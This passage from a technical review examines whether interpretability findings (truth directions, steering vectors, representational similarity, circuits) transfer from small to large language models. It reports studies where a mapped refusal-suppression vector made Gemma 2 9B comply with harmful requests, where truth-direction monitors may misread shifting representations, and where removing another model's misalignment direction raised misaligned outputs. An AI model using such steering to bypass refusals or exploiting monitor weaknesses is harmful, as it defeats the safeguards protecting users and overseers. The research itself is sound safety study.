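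| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons of both types | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Text with a likely or unlikely ending | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction from number comparisons had a much larger effect on translations in the larger model, while the direction from cities was about as effective in both models. The direction in the last row came from text that was neither true nor false, yet it also made the models accept many false translations. In the translation dataset, true statements are nearly always the more probable ones, so a direction for probable text can be mistaken for a direction for truth.

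These changes would have been hard to forecast. Nobody could have calculated from the opposite directions at 13 billion parameters that they would merge by 70 billion. The power law for probe error predicts how accurate a newly trained probe will be, but not whether a direction found on one kind of statement will work on another.

A truth direction may not be stable even within one model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives the example of a long conversation about the model's own consciousness. At first, the model may represent denying that it has conscious experiences as more factual than claiming to have them, but this may later reverse. A monitor that reads a fixed direction could then give the wrong answer.

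### Features that are not single directions

Several findings contradict the strong version of the hypothesis. According to the survey, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers as a spiral when adding them. Llama 3 70B represents the periodic table in a similar way, so these shapes do not seem to be limited to small models.

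Good results from linear probes cannot rule out that a model represents related concepts as points on a circle. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a linear probe for "Tuesday" could be perfectly accurate even though the days do not have seven independent directions.

Training data may matter more than model size in determining which relations are linear. The survey describes experiments on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that used a linear function to predict the second half of a fact from the first. This worked for relations whose two halves often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals. It failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, although earlier work found that models had learned both kinds of fact well. The evidence so far is only a correlation, but if frequency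 is the cause, developers could forecast which relations will be linear by counting pairs in the training data.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

Researchers cannot copy a direction directly from a small model to a large one, because the models' residual streams have different widths. Copying can fail even between models of the same size. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that copying a steering vector unchanged between Pythia models from separate training runs reversed its effect.

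Researchers therefore first fit an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant:

activation in the large model ≈ A × activation in the small model + p

Researchers run the same text through both models and save each model's activation at every token, usually from layers at a similar relative depth. They then choose the matrix A and the vector p that bring the two sides as close together as possible on average. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so A has about 8.3 million entries.

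A concept direction is typically the difference between two activations, h₁ and h₂, so the constant cancels:

(A h₁ + p) − (A h₂ + p) = A (h₁ − h₂)

Multiplying the small model's direction by A therefore gives the corresponding direction in the large model. This requires no labelled examples from the large model.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that such a map exists between any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They reason that both models learn the same underlying features and differ mainly in which directions represent them. The match can only be partial, because the vectors mapped from Gemma 2 2B cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

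Bello and colleagues fitted the map on 10 million tokens and used it to transfer steering vectors from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion-parameter one. A mapped vector for suppressing refusals made the larger model comply with harmful requests about as often as the larger model's own vector did. Each measurement averaged only 15 responses, so the test could have missed moderate differences. On multiple-choice tasks, the effects of mapped vectors also correlated closely with the effects of the larger model's own vectors. They note that another team found mixed or negative results with affine maps, and they leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

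### What carries over and what does not

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) measured how much information an affine map loses. They ran the early layers of a small model, mapped the result into a larger model from the same family, and used the larger model's later layers to finish the prediction. The table gives the loss in nats.

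| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small model's early layers, large model's later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The combined model never did better than the small model alone, and in the Pythia and Gemma pairs it did much worse. A map can therefore be good enough for steering while losing much of what the large model needs to predict text.

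Probes carried over well in the Pythia pair. Chen and colleagues mapped the larger model's activations down to the smaller one and applied the smaller model's probes without retraining. Averaged over eight classification tasks, their accuracy was close to that of probes trained on the larger model. In the Gemma pair, steering vectors for the language of a response worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to do better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse.

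An SAE moved to a larger model was a useful starting point for further training but was not good enough to use directly. In Gemma 2 9B, it left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. In the Pythia pair, an SAE that started from the transferred one needed 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch to explain about 90% of the variance, even counting the computation used to fit the map. This assumes that the small model's SAE already exists.

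Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of SAE latents in the GPT-2 pair. They had another model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, such as replacing a list of fruit with a list of pets. They classed latents that were active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This may be because larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific concepts, which have no counterpart in the smaller model. If so, transfer would be least reliable for the concepts that are new in the larger model.

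### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest size gap so far, using the Qwen3 family. Its method relies on a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one writes a text explanation of an activation and the other reconstructs the activation from that text.

Vitenko took 35 points in one solution by Qwen3 1.7B where the model was about to question its own work. At each point, Vitenko edited the explanation so that it predicted the next step of the solution instead, then reconstructed an activation from each version. Averaging the differences between these pairs of activations gave a single direction. Adding it at paragraph breaks makes the model check its work less often and so use fewer tokens. Vitenko then used affine maps to transfer the direction to three larger models.

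| Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) | Change on competition problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The first two columns of results are for 400 ordinary test questions. The savings are similar partly because Vitenko chose, for each model, the intervention strength that came closest to the smallest model's saving. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5% to 7.2% longer, which is better evidence of transfer than the similar savings.

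Mapping a direction seems to weaken it somewhat. Vitenko also built a simpler direction by subtracting average activations. In Qwen3 8B, the version built from that model's own activations reduced token use by 26.7%, compared with 22.0% for the version mapped from the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The explanations transferred much less successfully. Vitenko mapped activations from the larger models down to the smallest one, used the original autoencoder to turn them into text explanations and back, and mapped the results back to the larger models. This recovered 0.334 of the variance for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.386 for the 30-billion one, compared with 0.632 for the model the autoencoder was trained on. Without the text step, the maps recovered 0.584 and 0.686, so most of the loss came from turning the activations into text and back.

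The explanations also contained little that was specific to the larger models. Differences between the explanations for a larger model and the 1.7-billion-parameter model correlated only weakly, at 0.07 to 0.19, with differences in how likely the two models were to start doubting. Vitenko did not test the explanations on the 235-billion-parameter model.

### Transfer is not a forecast

All these methods need activations from the larger model to fit the map, so they can transfer a direction to an existing model but cannot forecast the internal properties of an untrained one. A forecast would have to predict A and p, or at least how well a map will work, from smaller models alone. Researchers could measure how map quality changes across several pairs of small models and extrapolate to a larger pair, but none of these studies did so.

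The same limit applies to methods that avoid pairwise maps. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained one dictionary of latents on four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. Researchers can add another model without changing the dictionary or its descriptions, but they still have to train a new encoder and decoder on that model's activations.

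Transfer could still save some work for a safety team with many labelled examples, which could train a probe on a small model and adapt it to the large one using only unlabelled text. If the team has kept the labelled examples, it can also run them through the large model and train a new probe directly, which avoids the errors introduced by mapping between the two models.

### Misalignment directions on the same base model

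A direction can fail to transfer even between models of the same size that started from the same parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice or insecure code. Earlier work had found that models trained on different bad examples developed very similar misalignment directions, which suggested that one direction could detect or correct misalignment in all of them.

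Li and colleagues found that the similarity between directions depends on the format of the training data. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77. For medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, so the directions were almost perpendicular. In a Qwen2.5 model, the directions from medical advice and from the same advice rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

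They then tried to correct the model trained on medical advice by removing a direction from its activations.

| Direction removed | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the other model's direction more than tripled the rate of misaligned responses. This is a single test on one model, and such a large increase is surprising because the two directions are almost perpendicular. Even so, a team that assumed the two models shared a misalignment direction could have made its model worse.

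Li and colleagues had more success predicting where misalignment would appear. Before training on harmful data, they measured how far the base model's activations for each of 822 prompts were from the average activation for the training data. Prompts closer to the average later drew more harmful responses, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each combination, so predictions for individual prompts would be less accurate. The method also requires knowing which harmful data the model will be trained on.

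## Whether representations converge as models grow

Mapped directions cannot help forecast a larger model before it exists. But if models approached one common representation as they grew, successive sizes would differ less and less, and the largest existing model would be a good guide to the next one. The evidence for this convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

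Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either come to represent the world that produced them.

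Model size matters in this account because a larger model can express more representations. If one representation is best, two large models are both likely to reach it, while two small models may settle on different approximations. This gives more reason to trust a forecast from one large model to a still larger one than a forecast from small models, whose representations should differ most from each other and from the best one.

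Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also ran images from Wikipedia through vision models and the images' captions through language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely the similarities among its representations of the captions matched those among the vision models' representations of the images.

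### Global and local similarity

Researchers compare two models by running the same inputs through both and checking whether inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other, because they cannot compare the activations number by number.

Global measures use every pair of inputs. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

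X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. The bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

Local measures use only nearby inputs. Huh and colleagues found the 10 nearest neighbours of each input in each model and calculated the share that the two models had in common. If two of the 10 are the same, the score for that input is 0.2. The final score is the average over all inputs.

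### Higher scores without real agreement

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even if they have nothing in common, partly because they are wider. For two sets of independent random activations with width d and n inputs, linear CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With the 1,024 inputs that Huh and colleagues used, that gives 0.2 at a width of 256, 0.5 at 1,024 and 0.8 at 4,096. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so the effect is smaller. It barely affects the neighbour score, since chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width.

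The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and reporting only the best result favours models with more layers, as in the studies of evaluation awareness. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Score every pair of layers with the images and captions correctly matched, and keep the highest score.
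2. Shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer match, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times, to see how high the score can get by chance.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores and the real one from lowest to highest. The 191st is the threshold, which chance alone exceeds at most 5% of the time.
5. Calculate (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and replace any negative result with 0.

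A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models' representations converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

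### Which inputs are related, and how closely

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. It links all 1,024 inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, which is the connected network with the shortest possible total length, and then counts the links that two models' trees share.

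After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the number generally rose with model size. These shared-link scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour scores. You et al. conclude that agreement about which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. The high correlation therefore partly results from how the tree is constructed.

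Their results on distance are more informative. They gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|ln(length in model 1) − ln(length in model 2)| / τ)

The constant τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for 39% of a full match. At that setting, the average local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At τ = 0.01, both were below 6%. A stricter test must lower the scores, but it also flattened the rise of both scores with model size.

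If this pattern holds between language models, a forecaster could expect a larger model to group inputs much as a smaller one does. That would not be enough to forecast a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, which also depends on distances.

### A failed extrapolation to newer models

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested whether the original trend could predict newer models. They fitted straight lines of neighbour score against benchmark performance for the language models in the 2024 paper. They then applied these lines to newer models that beat the strongest original model on at least one benchmark.

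On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the trend predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their average would have (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). It did better on a common-sense benchmark and on text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. As with outlier dimensions, how regular the trend looked depended heavily on which quantity was on the horizontal axis.

Koepke and colleagues also questioned how local the neighbour score is. The 10 nearest of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, which may have little in common beyond a broad category. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million inputs, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models or pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When they again counted the nearest 1% as neighbours, agreement between vision and language models was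 stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

The captions may explain part of the failure. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that this consistency changes with size within a model family. Scores could therefore rise because larger models are less sensitive to wording, rather than because their representations of the scene are closer to those of vision models.

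### Agreement between language models

Agreement between language models is usually higher than agreement between language and vision models, and it matters more for forecasting one language model from others. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models from different families on detailed descriptions of images. Within each category of image, the distances between descriptions fell in almost the same order across models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

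Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found much less agreement among 16 models on ordinary web text. Over all pairs of sentences, the average rank correlation between two models' distances was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.31 when they compared each sentence with only the nearest 20% of the others, and to 0.10 with the nearest 0.5%. Their models included older designs such as GPT-2, and they compared only the second-to-last layers, which may partly explain the lower agreement.

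This result and Gröger and colleagues' finding that local agreement is more robust can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement rises with capability, while Wu and Khosla asked which is stronger within a given pair of models. Global agreement can be higher at every size without rising. Limiting the comparison to nearby sentences also leaves a narrow range of distances, which tends to lower any correlation.

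### Networks that differ only in width

These comparisons use released models, which differ in data and design as well as size. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test by training networks that differed only in width and comparing them throughout training.

Comparing networks of different widths requires care because widening a network can change how it learns. In one standard mathematical scheme, an extremely wide network hardly changes its internal features during training and only learns to combine the random features it started with. Vyas and colleagues used maximal update parametrisation (μP), which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width so that training changes the activations by a similar amount in every network. With the Adam optimiser, for example, μP halves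 the learning rate of most weight matrices when the width doubles.

Sufficiently wide networks then had similar losses and gave similar outputs for individual test examples. The inputs to their neurons also had similar distributions. If one network represented two examples similarly in a given layer, the others did too, and transformers had nearly identical attention patterns. These similarities did not require individual neurons to match across networks.

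The width at which networks nearly agreed depended on the task:

| Training data | Width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | 128 | One pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet, photographs | About 512 | Four passes |
| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia articles | About 4,000 | One pass |

On ImageNet and text, networks of all widths agreed early in training, and then the narrower ones fell behind, starting with the narrowest. One cause was random variation between training runs, which shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Averaging the outputs of several networks can remove this variation, but averaged narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrowness also caused a systematic error. By the end of training, loss followed a power law in width plus a constant (R² above 0.99).

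This is the strongest evidence that a small model can show what a larger one will be like inside. It also suggests a practical test of whether the differences between successive widths are shrinking. But the width needed for agreement grows with training time, and Wikitext-103 has only about 100 million tokens, while Llama 2's training data had about 20,000 times as many. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results apply only at a fixed training time, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text and also make them deeper.

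### Changes in geometry with size

Some properties seem to change abruptly between small and large models. In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), Xu studied seven Pythia models and three from other families. Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's activations reflect the directions the language-model head uses more than they reflect an equal number of random directions.

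Representations matched in the middle layers of every model. In the late layers, the match weakened during training in models up to 1,024 wide, even though their loss kept improving, but it held in models at least 2,048 wide. It weakened because a few dominant directions had moved away from those the output head uses. Removing these dominant directions restored the match, so the small models still had the underlying structure.

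In Pythia, the change occurs between the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe for in-context information also improved sharply between these sizes, though nobody has shown that the two changes are connected. Depth probably doesn't explain Xu's result, because the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers but behave differently. A forecaster who had studied only the three smallest Pythia models would have expected the match to keep weakening in larger ones, and loss curves would not have indicated the change.

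In November 2026 Xu replaced the preprint with a different study, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, so the result about size comes from the earlier version. The new study covers ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and examines the 5% of directions in the final vector that least affect the head's output scores. In every model, changes along these directions altered the next-token probabilities several times as much, on average, as random changes of the same length. These directions often determine the choice between the most likely tokens. Two models could therefore score as nearly the same on similarity measures based on distance, such as CKA, and still make different predictions.

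In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) reports that the effect of model size depends on the subject of the problem. Anderson counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in activations during written reasoning. Between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter one, the count fell from 501 to 274 for legal problems but hardly changed for science (237 and 235) or mathematics (501 and 501). Two models are too few to establish a trend. The count of 501 also appears three times, which suggests that the method may have had an upper limit that hid changes in mathematics.

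*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the distances between a prompt's tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree, and found that model size had little effect. The table gives the median for the final layer. Lower values mean the distances are more tree-like.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
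|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0.422 |
| Programming | 0.655 | 0.676 | 0.522 |
| Common sense | 0.670 | 0.648 | 0.444 |
| Truthfulness | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.468 |

Assuming no change from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters would give an error of at most 0.051, compared with 0.127 to 0.204 for using Qwen2.5 7B to predict the Llama model of similar size. Differences between layers were larger still, with values near 1 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B.

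The formula that Yang and colleagues give cannot produce a result above 0.5, so they must have calculated these values differently. It is therefore unclear how tree-like the models are. Comparing the values across model sizes is still useful if the calculation was the same for every model.

Training choices may explain many of the differences between model families. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that batch size and weight decay strongly affect effective rank, and that no existing measure of geometry reliably predicts task performance. The order in which geometry changes during training may be more consistent across models than the final values of these measures. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found the same sequence of three geometric phases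 in OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion.

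## Circuits in models of different sizes

Two models can represent their inputs differently and still process them in the same steps. A circuit from a small model might therefore help forecast the algorithm, the components or the size of a larger model's circuit. So far there is good evidence only that it helps forecast the algorithm, and only on simple tasks.

### How researchers find a circuit

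The best-studied task is indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of such cases. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) identifies which of the model's 144 attention heads are responsible.

They started at the output and worked backwards. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If this greatly reduced the model's preference for "Mary", the head mattered. Researchers call this kind of replacement patching. The team then patched earlier heads to see which of them influenced the heads they had already found. The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and its main steps are:

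1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to make later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To check the circuit, the team ablated (switched off) the heads outside it by fixing their outputs at an average value. The circuit still did most of the task but failed some of the strictest tests. GPT-2 small has backup heads, which copy the name only when researchers switch off the regular name movers, so ablating a component may do little harm even if the model normally relies on it.

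### The same steps in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in six Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). The four tasks were indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun to fit a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, because testing every connection separately would have taken too long. They then kept the fewest connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

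All the models except the smallest learned the tasks about equally well and after similar amounts of text. Name-mover heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the model learned indirect object identification. In further tests, models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned this task at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the models in between.

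For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues also measured how much of the effect on the answer passed through each step of the algorithm. In the five models that learned the task, the share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. These shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed. The models differed slightly. For example, the 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads and detects the repeated name with induction heads instead.

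The individual heads changed much more. In that model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance did not drop. So even for a single model, a forecaster who knows which head does a job early in training may not be able to predict which head will do it later.

The same type of attention head can also help one model answer correctly and hinder another. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the probability of the names they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found the same overall circuit in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. In that model, though, the corresponding head lowers the probability of only the wrong name and is the most important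 head in the circuit. Similar heads also help in Pythia.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared which type of head mattered most for this task in four models. Name movers mattered most in GPT-2 small and in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, while S-inhibition heads mattered most in OLMo 1B. In Pythia 1B, the most important were previous-token heads, which pass information about each word to the next position. These results are consistent with those of Tigges and colleagues, because every model can contain all the steps even if their importance differs. Backup heads could also make name movers look less important in some models than in others. The paper recommends that researchers find the circuit again in each new model.

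### A falling share and a rising number

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues measured circuit size on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Each prompt repeats a sequence of five random words, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time. They used ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. They ran it 15 times on each of five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The last column of the table is the average share of connections kept multiplied by the number of possible connections.

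| Pythia model | Heads and MLPs | Possible connections | Share kept | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 54 | 1,324 | 30.9% | about 410 |
| 160M | 156 | 11,467 | 12.3% | about 1,410 |
| 410M | 408 | 80,581 | 4.4% | about 3,550 |
| 1B | 144 | 10,009 | 9.1% | about 910 |
| 1.4B | 408 | 80,581 | 2.8% | about 2,260 |

From 70 to 410 million parameters, the number of connections in the circuit grows almost ninefold, while their share of all possible connections falls to a seventh of what it was. The share can fall because each component can read from every component in earlier layers, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A forecast that larger models will have smaller circuits could therefore be right if "smaller" refers to the share of possible connections but wrong if it refers to the number of connections.

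The number of components seems to predict circuit size better than the number of parameters does. A power law in parameters, drawn through the 70M and 410M models, predicts about 15,900 connections at 1.4 billion parameters, about seven times the actual number. The four smaller models average 7.9 circuit connections per component. Applying that ratio to the 1.4B model's 408 components gives about 3,200 connections, which is 43% too high. Developers choose the number of components before training, so they could make this forecast in advance.

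Even an error of 43% is hard to interpret because circuit size depends so much on the threshold. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold that Bayat Makou and colleagues tried changed the size by a factor of two to three. They also chose the threshold separately for each model, and the circuits they used to make that choice matched the whole model's output less closely at 1.4 billion parameters than at 70 million. Matching the larger model's output as closely would probably have required a circuit with more connections.

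Tigges and colleagues used the same 80% target for every model, which makes the comparison fairer. They counted components instead of connections and found that larger models tended to need more components, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. With only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and only the correlation for the task about years did.

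Circuit sizes from different studies cannot be combined into one trend. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, studied how CodeLlama 13B evaluates logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". One circuit used 1,041 of 3,872,820 possible connections (0.03%) and came within 3 percentage points of the full model's accuracy. The copying circuit in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model has more connections, but the task and the search method were different. The CodeLlama study also divided each head's inputs into three groups, which increases the number of possible connections.

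Forecasting which connections a circuit will contain would be even harder. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search for a circuit on the same model with new words of similar frequency, the two circuits shared 80% of their combined connections at 70 million parameters but only 39% at 1.4 billion. Yet the circuits were largely interchangeable. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for most word frequencies alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Many different sets of connections seem to work about equally well, and the search finds one of them.

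### Circuits for different tasks

If models reuse the same parts for many tasks, a forecaster has fewer circuits to predict. Merullo and colleagues compared the attention heads that GPT-2 medium uses for indirect object identification with those it uses to answer questions about the colour of an object in a list, such as a pencil listed with a necklace and a lighter. The tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads. The main difference was that the colour task used "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about the object in the question, instead of S-inhibition heads.

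GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its S-inhibition heads were active on this task, but they did not single out the wrong colours. When the researchers changed four heads to act as they do in indirect object identification, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap alone, because the researchers used the circuit from one task to work out how to improve accuracy on the other.

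*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) showed that overlap alone can mislead, using six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, Li and Subramani defined the circuit as the 10% of units that mattered most. The circuit for a task contained the units that appeared in at least half of its example circuits. They did this once with whole heads and MLPs as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

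| Measure | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but hardly specific to the task, since removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to the task, but they shared few neurons from one example to the next. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents, which the researchers tried only on Gemma 2 2B, gave similar results to the neuron circuits.

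This trade-off makes it hard to choose what to forecast. A prediction that certain MLPs will matter for a task in a larger model could easily come true because those MLPs matter for almost every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. A prediction about neurons would be more informative, but the small model has few stable neurons to base it on.

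The circuits found also depend on the search method. When Li and Subramani used another way of scoring importance, they found the same trade-off but quite different circuits. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLPs. The original method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Converting a small model's circuit

In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) came closest to predicting a larger model's circuit. They scored the importance of each head and MLP in a small model and used a matrix to convert these scores into scores for the larger model's components. They trained the matrix so that the components with high scores reproduced the larger model's output. In the hardest test, they trained the matrix on five tasks and used it on a sixth.

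The score is the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Circuits converted from Llama 3 1B to 3B averaged 0.44 on new tasks, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the 3B model and 0.25 for circuits converted with an untrained matrix. The results for other pairs of models come from a multiple-choice task and are the best scores from several ways of training the matrix.

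| Models | Converted circuit | Circuit found directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 |

The converted circuit did about as well at 8 billion parameters as at 3 billion, while the circuit found directly did twice as well at 8 billion as at 3 billion. Conversion may therefore have seemed successful at 3 billion partly because the direct search there was poor. With the untrained matrix's 0.25 as the baseline, conversion closed about a third of the gap to the direct circuit for Llama 3 8B and about a seventh for Qwen2.5 3B.

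As with the maps for concept directions, training the matrix requires the larger model. Shao and colleagues also tried a rule that matches components by relative depth, which requires only the two models' architectures. This rule scored 0.25 on every task, no better than the untrained matrix.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Circuit research on large models is still fairly rare. Shao and colleagues noted in April 2026 that most circuit research concerned models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. In an early attempt on a larger model, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*) studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it identifies the letter that labels the correct answer.

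The Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25% and 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, compared with 68% for the largest model. The smaller models therefore had no working circuit to compare with the large one's. The study could test whether the search methods work at the largest model's size, but not whether a small model's circuit carries over to a larger one.

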